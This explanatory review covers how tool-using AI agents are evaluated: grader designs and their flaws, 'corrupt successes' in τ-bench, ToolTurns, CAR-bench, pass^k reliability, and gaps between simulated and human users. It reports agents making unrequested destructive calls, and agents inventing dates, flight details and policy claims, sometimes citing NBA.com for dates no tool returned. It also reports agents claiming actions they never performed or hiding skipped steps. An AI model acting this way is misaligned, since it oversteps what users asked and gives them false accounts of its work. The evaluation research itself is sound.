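A developer can compare the agent's calls with an expected list, check for required and forbidden events along the way, inspect the final state, or give the whole trajectory to a language model. Each of these can fail a good run and pass a bad one. The runs in the table are invented, and all of them follow the request to let Tom in from ten to eleven:

| Grader | A correct run it would mark down | A bad run it would pass |
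|---|---|---|
| Expected calls | The agent registers Tom before turning on remote access, but the list has the reverse order | The agent makes the listed calls, then tells the user that Tom can come at any time |
| Required and forbidden events | The agent uses a function the developer overlooked, which registers a guest and grants access in one call | The agent also deletes another guest, which nobody had thought to forbid |
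| Final state | The agent registers "Tom (boiler)" where the expected record has "Tom" | The agent unlocks the front door to test the connection and locks it again ten minutes later |
| Model as judge | The judge objects that the user never asked for remote access | The agent grants access to guest G-471 instead of G-417, and the judge overlooks the swapped digits |

Comparing calls with a list works best when only one order is possible, and Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of steps.

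Lu and colleagues relax the order by writing down milestones, events that must happen, and minefields, events that must not. When a user wants to send a text while cellular service is off, the milestones are:

- The agent turns on cellular service.
- It looks up the contact, before or after that.
- It calls the messaging tool correctly, after both.
- The database then contains a message with the right number and roughly the right text.

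Each milestone gets a value from 0 to 1 for how closely some event in the run matches it. The program looks for the best match that respects the required order and averages the values into $M^{+}$. It scores the minefields in the same way to get $M^{-}$, and the final score is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} M^{+} & \text{if } M^{-} = 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A run that fully meets three of the four milestones and matches the last at 0.8 scores 0.95. The same run scores zero if it triggers a minefield. In one scenario, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that provides it, so any call to the tool that subtracts times would have to include an invented value. GPT-4 made such a call with an invented time and scored zero.

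Partial credit can count a run as a success even when it misses the event the user cared about. Hwang and colleagues counted a score above 0.55 as a success, and a run that completely misses one of four milestones can still reach 0.75. Milestones also take a lot of work. Two experts wrote the 1,032 scenarios, and one of them played the agent to check that the milestones were fair.

### What a final state leaves out

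The leaderboard's multi-turn grader checks the state after each user message. According to its code, which Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) reviewed in *CAREFUL-Bench*, the grader runs the agent's calls on one copy of the simulated services and the reference calls on another. The agent passes the turn if both copies end up with the same visible state and the agent's results include everything the reference calls returned.

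Extra calls don't count against the agent as long as the resulting state is correct, so it can delete a file and create it again. But if the agent stops to ask a question in a turn where the reference makes a call, it fails that turn, and therefore the whole conversation, because the scripted user never answers.

Kovalenko and Redchych ran each of the 128 functions to see what it changed, then had two people and two language models judge which changes were destructive, such as deleting data, contacting other people or spending money. They re-scored saved runs from 11 open models, failing any run that included a destructive call missing from the reference or certain other kinds of waste. The ranking barely changed, but the leading model lost 14.5 points to unrequested destructive calls.

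They also report that no model completed more than 6 of 712 conversations while getting user confirmation for every destructive call, even when the simulated user could answer. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because their definition of a destructive call includes filing a support ticket and pressing a brake pedal, and a user who has just asked the agent to post a message may not want to confirm it. The 14.5 points are better evidence of a problem, because those calls went beyond what the user had asked for.

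Liu and Han examined how the grader handles missing information. In two of the leaderboard's four categories, the user leaves out a detail or the agent lacks a function for one turn. Under the official instructions, the agent should then ask or explain, but the grader skips that turn, so an agent that guesses gets the same credit for it as one that asks. The grader once included a check for this, but the developers removed it after eight days.

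Each of these conversations is paired with a version in which nothing is missing. Liu and Han used 223 such pairs to score whether an agent acts when it has what it needs and holds back when it doesn't. GPT-5.4 acted in 83.4% of the complete cases and held back in 78.0% of the incomplete ones. Its average of 80.7% was the highest of the seven models. Under the official grader, it ranked sixth of the seven on the same incomplete conversations.

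They then added one line to GPT-5.4's input telling it not to ask questions. Its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, while its average on the pairs showed no clear change. A substantial part of GPT-5.4's poor result therefore comes from checking with the user. A developer who used this score to choose a model to control a lock or a bank account could easily pick one that guesses instead of asking.

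### Successes that break the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right final state by improper means. They looked for such runs in τ-bench, the test with simulated airline and retail customers. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, accepts a successful run only if the agent passes six further checks:

- Its actions followed the company's rules.
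- What it said about those rules was true.
- It did what it claimed to have done.
- The prices, dates and other data it reported came from its tools.
- It respected the user's stated wishes.
- It answered the user's direct questions.

GPT-5 judged the transcripts. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded before and after the six checks, and the share of tasks on which all four runs succeeded:

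| Model and domain | Success | Success with all checks | All four runs | All four runs with all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral Large 3, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

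Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt. In retail, the checks also reversed the ranking of Kimi and Mistral, so the choice of grader can determine which model looks better.

Corrupt successes vary in seriousness. Nearly half of Kimi's violations in the airline tasks were false statements about policy, which can mislead a customer but don't issue an undeserved refund. Mistral's violations included invented flight details and wrong refund calculations. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action after the customer had confirmed it, then never made the call. The checks treat these as equally disqualifying, so the percentages measure how often something went wrong, not how much harm it did.

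Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had called corrupt and agreed with it in about 94% to 95% of cases. This is good evidence that the violations were real, but we can't tell from it how many the judge missed, so the true rates could be higher. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents, and it may have been more lenient with its own runs, so its lead is less certain than it appears in the table.

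### Three records of one run

A transcript may also be incomplete or misleading. The 300-task test from Ye and colleagues keeps three records of each run: a trace of the agent's messages and calls, a log kept by each service of the requests it received, and a snapshot of the environment after the run. In the lock example, the trace would contain the agent's call, the lock's log would show which request arrived, and the snapshot would show who can open the door.

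The task score is a safety score multiplied by a weighted sum of completion and recovery from errors. A safety score of zero makes the total zero, so an agent can't make up for a serious violation by finishing the rest of the job.

Ye and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this grading alone. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the grader's source code and the full conversations from more than 2,000 runs, including every tool call, but not the service logs or snapshots. The model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full system had found, and 15 of 118 failures to recover from errors.

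This judge saw the trajectory, although they describe the result as a weakness of judges that can't. Their own explanation fits better: the full system finds safety violations by applying fixed rules to the parameters of the calls, while the language model applied the same rules unreliably, and its output sometimes justified the agent's violations. Code is better than a language model at detecting small differences between parameters, such as G-471 in place of G-417.

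The 44% miss rate is also uncertain, because it rests on only 27 violations. A standard 95% interval runs from about 28% to 63%. The rate excludes violations that both graders missed.

### Grading without a real database

Inspecting the final state usually requires working software, which can take a long time to build. Chuang and colleagues replace the software with language models. One model simulates the tools, and another reads the conversation and keeps a structured record, or proxy state, of what the database would contain. In the lock example, the record would gain a guest called Tom once the simulated AddGuest reported success. At the end, a judge compares the proxy state and the agent's replies with the expected outcome.

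After each call, the model that keeps the record rewrites it from the whole history instead of editing the previous version, so that an early mistake doesn't have to persist. Human reviewers found 92% of 50 sampled updates correct. When a weaker model kept the record, the share of conversations in which a simulated tool invented information rose from 1.3% to 3.6%.

Chuang and colleagues wrote 208 scenarios about shopping and account management and held back 51 for testing. They report more than 90% agreement between human reviewers and the judges. But two experts and the judge all agreed in only 82.7% of cases on whether the agent had completed the user's goal, which is the result most developers want to know. This measure is stricter because disagreement between the two experts also lowers it.

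Changing the models behind the simulation and the judge changed the scores considerably:

| Agent | Default setup | GPT-5 simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 85.8% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 65.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7% | 62.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6% | 53.8% | 64.6% |

The agents' ranking stayed the same, so the method looks suitable for comparing them, but a single score is hard to interpret without knowing the setup. The judge can't be the only cause of the drop in the middle column, since the same judge gave higher scores in the last column.

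A simulated tool can also be more forgiving than a real one. For example, a language model simulating a lock might grant access for 29 February 2022, a date that doesn't exist. Developers should therefore test at least the riskiest calls on the real software before releasing an agent.

### When the test is wrong

Anthropic's guide describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The model used a loophole in the airline's policy to get the customer a better result than the task's designers had planned, but the test marked the run as a failure. The customer would presumably have been pleased, but the airline might have preferred the expected answer, and the task did not specify whose interests should take priority.

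Other errors are mistakes in grading. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce scientific results. One grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and ran the test in less restrictive software, the model scored 95%. The software changed at the same time, so the fixes may not account for the whole increase.

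The evaluation organization METR found tasks where the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. Agents that followed the instructions lost credit.

Liu and Han confirmed by hand that 31 items in the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard were faulty. They also cite an audit by Bhat and colleagues of four tool-calling leaderboards, including Berkeley's, in which graders and human reviewers disagreed 18.5% of the time. Wang, whom they also cite, raised one model's score on the Berkeley leaderboard from 0.00 to 0.96 by changing only the software that connected the model to the test.

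Cao and colleagues found flaws in τ-bench while reading its corrupt successes. Some tasks leave out legitimate alternatives, and sometimes a plain-language check accepts such an alternative while the database comparison rejects it. The simulated customer also sometimes confirms an action and ends the conversation in the same message, before the agent can carry out the action. If the expected database is the unchanged one, the agent passes by accident.

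Reading transcripts is the most reliable way to find such faults, and Anthropic says it doesn't trust a score until someone has read them. It also recommends writing a reference solution for every task and checking that the solution passes every grader. When a capable model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is more often broken than too hard.

Testing a grader on a reference solution can reveal that it fails correct work. To check whether it passes incorrect work, a developer can write a few bad runs on purpose, such as one that unlocks the front door for ten minutes, and confirm that the grader fails each of them.

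## How often do agents complete a whole conversation with tools?

After an agent lets Tom in, the user may ask who else can open the door tomorrow, and then ask the agent to remove one of those people. ToolTurns (Gholami et al., November 2026) measures how often agents complete a whole conversation of this kind. Each of its 2,620 problems has an incomplete opening request and two follow-ups, and the agent completes the conversation only if it satisfies all three.

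### Three requests and a big game

To create each problem, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a set of API endpoints, 26.5 on average, and had it write a natural request that left out details an agent would need. It also listed concrete values for two to four of those details. In the test, Qwen3-32B plays the user and reveals these values when the agent asks for them. After the agent answers, the simulated user writes a follow-up based on the conversation so far, and later a second one. It receives only the messages, not the tool calls, and an automatic check revises its weaker messages before they reach the agent. The tools return stored API responses where available, and otherwise responses written by a language model.

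The language model GPT-OSS-120B grades each of the three requests separately and passes a request only if the answer fully meets the user's need. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with human verdicts (kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

In the "big game" problem, the withheld details are the NBA, Los Angeles, the Lakers and October. An agent has to find out what the user means and then cope with bad data, because the basketball tool often returns errors or another team's games. Only two of the nine agents passed the opening request.

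One of them, Gemma 4, asked which game the user meant. When the schedule tool then returned Milwaukee Bucks games, Gemma ignored them, searched the web, and reported a Lakers game against the Boston Celtics on October 31, 2024. GPT-4o-mini never asked and told the user about a playoff game in July 2026. GPT-OSS asked the right question but then made up three dates for home games and attributed them to NBA.com. The simulated user couldn't see that no tool had returned those dates, so it asked what time one of those games started. Claude Opus 4.8 found a season opener on October 5, 2026, and said it couldn't confirm the time. Because the user had asked for the exact date and time, this honest partial answer failed the opening request and scored no higher than an invented one.

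Gemma's pass is also questionable. The grader compares an answer with the tool results, not with the real schedule. Gemma included 2024 in its search, while three other agents gave dates in 2026, so its "upcoming" game may have been two years in the past.

### How nine models did

The table shows the percentage of requests each agent satisfied and the percentage of conversations in which it satisfied all three requests. The last column is a separate rating of dialogue quality, from 0 to 1.

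| Model | Opening request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All requests | Whole conversations | Dialogue quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 39.8 | 0.809 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 67.9 | 37.7 | 0.685 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 36.4 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.7 | 63.9 | 62.0 | 64.5 | 33.9 | 0.740 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 | 29.0 | 0.709 |
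| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.6 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 60.9 | 29.3 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 57.0 | 25.1 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 26.0 | 0.817 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2 | 51.5 | 49.0 | 55.2 | 24.9 | 0.693 |

Even the best agent completed only two conversations in five, although it satisfied more than two-thirds of the requests. Much of that gap is arithmetic. If success on one request were independent of success on the others, Opus 4.8 would satisfy all three in

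$$0.696^3 \approx 34\%$$

of conversations. It actually completed 39.8%, and the other eight agents also did better than this calculation predicts, by between 5.6 and 8.2 points. Successes therefore tend to occur in the same conversations, much as errors in chained calls cluster in difficult tasks. Gholami and colleagues suggest that some problems are easier, or that an agent that finds the right tool early keeps benefiting from it.

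Opus's completion rate is much closer to the 34% expected if requests succeeded independently than to the almost 70% expected if every conversation succeeded or failed as a whole. Success on the opening request therefore only weakly predicts success on the follow-ups.

### A good conversation can still fail

The dialogue-quality rating combines judgments of consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability, all made by the same model that grades task success. Agents rank quite differently on dialogue quality than on task success. The rank correlation (ρ) is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.23 between dialogue quality and the share of requests satisfied, compared with 0.97 between the share of requests satisfied and the share of conversations completed.

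With only nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8. GPT-5.4-mini is a clearer case, with the highest quality rating but the second-lowest task success. It made the fewest API calls, 3.6 per conversation, which helped its efficiency rating. But it handled 28.3% of opening requests without calling any API, and it satisfied only 44.3% of those.

In one problem, the user asked about Samsung's Galaxy S23, but the tool's list of phone brands stopped at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini fetched the list twice, then told the user to try again. It failed all three requests but received a quality rating of 0.925. Opus told the user that the database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge. It passed all three requests with a quality rating of 0.60. Opus was more helpful here, but answering from its own knowledge would be dangerous if the user had asked for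 a bank balance or the list of people who can open a door.

### Why do follow-ups score lower?

All nine agents did worse on both follow-ups than on the opening request. On average, success fell from 67.9% to 59.4%. Laban and colleagues found a similar loss when they spread one task over several messages, but their experiment kept the task the same. In ToolTurns, the follow-ups are new requests, and they differ between agents because the simulated user writes them from each agent's conversation. Some build on an earlier mistake, like the question about the invented Lakers game.

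The grader also receives only the tool results from the current request, so it can misjudge answers that rely on earlier ones. In one conversation, a tool reported that the user's cryptocurrency wallet held 2.50 ETH and 3,000 USDC, and Gemma 4 relayed this correctly. The user then asked for a breakdown of the wallet. A second tool returned an empty list, so Gemma repeated the earlier figures. The grader marked them as fabricated because it didn't have the first tool's result. The figures weren't fabricated, but Gemma may still have deserved to fail for not mentioning that the two results conflicted.

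Gholami and colleagues searched the grader's explanations for words such as "fabricated" and found them in the explanations for 7.3% of failed opening requests and 16.5% of failed follow-ups. If all those follow-up verdicts were wrong, correcting them would raise the average follow-up score by about 6.7 points and remove most of the 8.5-point drop. The true effect is almost certainly smaller, because agents did sometimes invent answers, but nobody has measured it.

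Formatting errors account for part of the 16.2-point fall in GPT-OSS's score between the opening request and the second follow-up. In 56.1% of its conversations, GPT-OSS wrote at least one answer as plain text instead of using the command that ends a request. The simulated user then kept talking, and the grader judged whatever the agent said last.

The grader can also penalize an agent for correcting a tool. When a user asked for a meeting time in Pacific time, the time-zone tool didn't account for daylight saving and was an hour off. Opus gave the correct time, but the grader failed it because its answer differed from the tool's.

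### A customer, a policy and a database

Unlike ToolTurns, the tests in the τ-bench family give the agent a company policy to follow. In one airline task from the original version, a simulated customer wants to change the destination of a flight booked the day before from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The policy forbids changes to the customer's basic economy ticket but allows the agent to cancel it within 24 hours of booking. The customer has instructions to accept a cancellation and a new booking if a change is impossible. The agent has to refuse the change and find the permitted alternative, and a program then compares the database with the expected result.

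*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added phone support tasks, in which the customer can also act. For example, the agent can enable roaming in the company's system, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone. Each task combines several small faults. For every fault, the researchers wrote a function that creates it, the calls that fix it and a check that the phone works afterward. Combining the faults produces 2,285 possible tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

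They also ran the tasks without a customer, giving the agent a ticket that described the problem and direct control of the phone. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher this way than when guiding a customer, and o4-mini scored 25 points higher. The faults and checks were the same in both conditions, so this comparison is stronger evidence than the ToolTurns follow-ups do provide that working through another person makes a task harder. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of conversation, because the ticket also tells the agent what is wrong and what counts as success.

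The third version, which the software company Sierra describes in *τ³-Bench* (2026), added banking tasks and spoken conversations and corrected some of the older tasks. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a study of how to train smaller models, reports more than 75 corrections to the airline and retail tasks. That study used Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulated customer, whereas Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1. Scores from different versions and setups are therefore only roughly comparable.

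*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 97 banking tasks. The agent has to search 698 documents for the bank's rules, and 51 of the tools appear only in those documents. On average, a task needs 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending. Many agents failed because they carried out the requests in the order the customer gave them.

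Finding the right document is only part of the difficulty. Even when agents were given exactly the documents they needed, the best success rate was only 39.7%. About 23% of failures involved inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant a credit card.

Speech makes the older tasks much harder. According to Sierra, text agents scored about 85% with extended reasoning and 54% without it. Voice agents scored between 26% and 38% in realistic calls with accents, background noise and interruptions. If an agent mishears one letter of a confirmation code, it can't verify the customer's identity, and the rest of the task fails.

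### Succeeding every time

A company also needs to know whether an agent that solved a task once will solve it again. The τ-bench papers measure this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task. The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that it succeeds in at least one. If an agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and there are $N$ tasks, then

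$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right).$$

With a single attempt, the two are equal. Over four attempts, they can separate agents that have the same average:

| Agent | One attempt | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 75% of the time on every task | 75% | 32% | 99.6% |
| Always solves three-quarters of the tasks, never the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |

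The first agent would be better at writing code that a program can test, because a developer could run it four times and keep a version that works. The second would be better at customer service, because the company could pass the tasks the agent can't do to a person. A customer's request, such as a refund, gets only one attempt, so the company couldn't run the first agent four times and keep the best result.

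If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k is $\binom{c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$, the chance that $k$ of those runs picked at random all succeeded. With three successes in four runs, the estimate for $k = 2$ is $3/6$, or 50%.

When the banking tasks came out in March 2026, the best pass^4 was 13.4%, according to Shi and colleagues. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a later update, gives 9.3% for the same launch, probably because it used the setup with the best single-attempt score. In that update, GPT-5.5 did best, solving 37.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved only about 2% of them all four times ($0.374^4 \approx 0.02$), so most of its successes must come from tasks it solves fairly reliably.

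### Requests an agent can't satisfy

Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), in *CAR-bench*, measure consistency with a voice assistant for cars, though the simulated driver communicates by text. The agent has 58 tools and must follow 19 rules, such as checking the weather before it opens the sunroof. There are three kinds of task:

- In 100 ordinary tasks, the agent can do what the driver wants, such as changing the destination to Paris and taking the fastest route.
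- In 90 impossible tasks, the researchers remove a tool, a parameter or part of a tool's result. The agent passes only if it admits that it can't do what the driver asked.
- In 50 ambiguous tasks, the agent has to find a missing detail. If the driver's stored preferences contain the answer, asking the driver counts as a failure.

The grader checks the car's settings after every turn as well as at the end. An agent that opens a window by mistake fails even if it closes the window again, because the movement could distract the driver.

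The table shows the share of tasks that four models solved at least once in three attempts, and the share they solved every time, in percent:

| Model | Ordinary, once | Ordinary, every time | Impossible, once | Impossible, every time | Ambiguous, once | Ambiguous, every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93 | 80 | 71 | 48 | 68 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 66 | 82 | 60 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 61 | 81 | 57 | 70 | 42 |
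| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 57 | 45 | 31 | 46 | 22 |

GPT-5 solved about two-thirds of the ambiguous tasks at least once but only about a third every time, so its failures often came from inconsistency rather than inability. Opus 4.6 was the most reliable on ordinary tasks, but both GPT-5 models were more reliable at reporting that a request was impossible, a difference that a company would miss if it tested only ordinary requests.

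Kirmayr and colleagues examined tasks that a model failed at least once. On ambiguous tasks, about 90% of GPT-5's failures came from acting before it had the information it needed. On impossible tasks, GPT-4.1 often reported doing something it had no tool for. GPT-5 more often didn't mention that it couldn't perform a step, such as the weather check. A driver would find this omission harder to notice because the sunroof still opens.

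Repeated attempts also give the simulated driver more chances to make mistakes. Those mistakes alone lowered the share of tasks GPT-5 solved in all five attempts by 6 to 9 percentage points.

### Which tests are nearly solved?

Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom* and *τ³-Banking Benchmark* are leaderboards from a company that tests models independently. OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to models, runs its own airline tests. Together with the two papers above, they give these best scores:

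| Test | Best score found | Model | Near saturation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone support | 99.1% | JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 | Yes |
| Airline | 80.2% (October 2026) | Claude Fable 5 | Getting closer |
| Banking | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | No |
| ToolTurns, whole conversations | 39.8% | Claude Opus 4.8 | No |
| CAR-bench, all three attempts | 58% (average of the three task types) | Claude Opus 4.6 | No |

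GPT-4.1 scored 34% on phone support in June 2025, so agents have improved a lot on these tasks since then. The test can no longer separate the best models. It is also narrow, because every task combines faults from 15 groups. Since the code is public too, developers may have trained their models on similar tasks, though nobody has shown how much this contributed to the improvement.

An agent can score almost perfectly on phone support and still fail at other conversations with tools. GLM-5.2 has a near-perfect phone support score, but in ToolTurns it satisfied 67.9% of requests and completed 37.7% of the conversations. The two tests may have used different settings. Some ToolTurns problems also have broken tools, so even an excellent agent might not reach 100%.

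On the banking tasks, Grok 4.6 scored 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 50.5%. Each of the 97 tasks is worth about one percentage point, so these two and Qwen3.8 Max are effectively tied. The best score has roughly doubled since March, though this comparison is somewhat uncertain because Artificial Analysis and Sierra ran the test separately.

The airline test has only 50 tasks, so a few faulty tasks could hide much of the remaining difference between good agents. The CAR-bench scores are the most likely to be out of date, because the top-scoring model, Opus 4.6, already has several successors.

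## Do results from simulated users hold for real people?

An interactive test needs someone to answer the agent, and testing a single agent on ToolTurns takes thousands of conversations. Developers therefore use a language model, called the user simulator, to play the user. The simulator's mistakes usually count against the agent. Even a simulator that follows its instructions perfectly may be easier or harder for the agent to deal with than a real person.

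### What the simulator is told

In one τ-bench task, the simulator's instructions describe a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the right keyboard isn't available, the customer will exchange only the thermostat. The agent has to learn all this from the conversation.

In ToolTurns, Gholami and colleagues give the simulator one prompt for answering the agent's questions and another for writing follow-up requests. The first tells it to bring in the withheld details naturally instead of listing them all at once. The second leaves those details out. Both forbid it to make up things the agent said. The answering prompt also states that real users often "provide more information than strictly necessary", but the studies with real people below cast doubt on this.

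### How a simulator can spoil a run

A simulated user may reveal information too early. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives an example from τ-bench in which the simulated customer disclosed their date of birth despite instructions not to. In the lock example, if the simulated user volunteers "ten to eleven" in the first message, the agent has no reason to ask, so the test no longer measures whether it would have asked.

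Simulated users do just as much damage when they leave something out. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a test of agents that search health records, lists the errors that made its developers re-run simulations. Omitted conditions caused 41.8% of the re-runs, ending the conversation too soon caused 19.5%, and violating the conversation style, such as by revealing every goal at once, caused 15.4%. Correcting one kind of error sometimes introduced another.

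Simulators also invent facts. In the "big game" problem from ToolTurns, GPT-4o-mini failed to find the Lakers' first home game. The simulated user then said it had checked the team's website and that the game was on October 28 against the Sacramento Kings. Nothing in the conversation supported this, and the later requests relied on it. The rule against misquoting the agent didn't prevent this, because the simulator claimed to have found the date itself.

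In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues describe a joint test in which the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes found similar faults. The institutes tested whether agents leaked private data during 12 routine tasks, such as scheduling meetings and handling refunds. In a flight-booking task, one agent reported that it couldn't find the reservation details. The simulated user made up a confirmation number, flight times and a price, and the agent continued the task with them. In another run, the simulated user expressed impatience with the booking site and said it would book the flight itself, which ended the test early.

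In about 5% of the Singapore institute's runs, the simulated user acted as if it were the agent. After one agent reported that it had scheduled a meeting and emailed the notes, the simulated user replied, "Hello Harper. I can help with that", and asked where to find the notes. Most of these conversations recovered within a few turns, with no apparent effect on the scores. Simulated users also invented facts, more often in early versions of the test, and giving them more information about each scenario reduced this.

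Simulated users can also fail to follow long instructions. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reports that simulated users in τ-bench usually depart from their instructions late in a conversation. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), Teja, Talur and colleagues tested this with 500 travel-booking plans of 11 to 38 steps. The simulator had to try the options in a fixed order, and a script decided which bookings would succeed. In one run, the simulator was supposed to try Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, but it skipped to Friday when Monday failed.

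The assistant's style of reply made a large difference. The table shows how often the same simulator, Qwen3-235B, completed the whole plan correctly, with its ordinary prompt and with a prompt that made it write down its progress and next step at every turn:

| What the assistant's reply contained | Ordinary prompt | With written notes |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the task and whether it succeeded | 62.8% | 96.0% |
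| Only success or failure | 72.6% | 93.2% |
| Every value tried so far | 82.0% | 90.6% |
| The latest attempt, plus other suggestions if it failed | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| The latest attempt | 92.8% | 94.2% |

An agent that repeats what it has just tried helps the simulator keep track of the conversation. Two equally capable agents could therefore get different scores because one writes more informative replies. Real users may also benefit from this, but a person who wants a taxi is unlikely to forget which cars were unavailable.

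Keeping notes works only if the simulator is capable enough. Notes raised DeepSeek V3.1's completion rate from 84.6% to 97.4% but lowered the rate for Qwen3-32B, the smallest model tested, from 25.2% to 16.8%. Simply repeating the goal at every turn lowered Qwen3-235B's rate from 72.6% to 64.2%.

### How common are serious mistakes?

Audits of shorter tasks are more reassuring. Shi and colleagues had two annotators check 194 of their banking conversations, and only four contained a simulator error that could have prevented a correct agent from succeeding. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), another test of tool-using agents, reviewers judged four of 312 simulated replies incorrect.

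Many mistakes are also harmless. Barres and colleagues examined 20 simulator errors in retail tasks. Eleven broke the conversation rules, for example by mixing a tool call with ordinary text, and agents could usually recover from these. Most of the serious errors were among the three cases where the simulator ended the conversation too soon and the four where it omitted a condition.

Even rare errors add up when a test requires success in every attempt, as they did in CAR-bench.

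The choice of simulator can also change an agent's score even when the simulator makes no obvious mistakes. *AppWorld-UL* describes its results as stable, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points across simulators. But the same agent scored 39.2% when GPT-4.1 played the user and 44.5% when GPT-5 did, a difference that could easily change leaderboard rankings if developers used different simulators.

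These audits check whether the simulator followed its script. A simulator could do so without error and still behave quite unlike a customer.

### Replacing the simulator with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulators with people directly. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. Three people attempted each task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

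They summarized the similarity in an index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four of the scores describe the user's behavior. For a behavior that occurs at rate $m$ in the simulator and $h$ in people, the similarity is

$$\frac{2\min(m, h)}{m + h} \times 100.$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, for a similarity of about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a similarity of about 7.

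The fifth score compares ratings of the agent. The sixth is based on the calibration error, which is found by grouping tasks by difficulty and averaging the gaps between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The table compares two simulators with the agreement between separate groups of people:

| Score | People | DeepSeek V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
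| Amount of information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Match in success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **60.3** |

DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest index of all the simulators. It fell furthest short in style, which includes politeness and the use of dashes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much less like a person, but it matched people's success rates about as closely as one group of people matched another. A second table in the paper implies a slightly better match between people, 93.1. A developer who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds should therefore judge simulators by how closely they match people's success rates, not by the index.

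Newer models weren't reliably better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an index of 74.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released much later, had 61.7.

One retail task shows how a customer's phrasing can affect the conversation. The customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", got an authentication error, and was asked to try again. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same facts in polite, complete sentences, and the agent found the order immediately. The simulated customer finished in three turns and the human in eight.

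The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues describe simulators as an "easy mode" because they cooperate, supply information early and rarely push back. The agent succeeded less often with the four models trained specifically to imitate users than with people, but the researchers attribute this to poor instruction-following.

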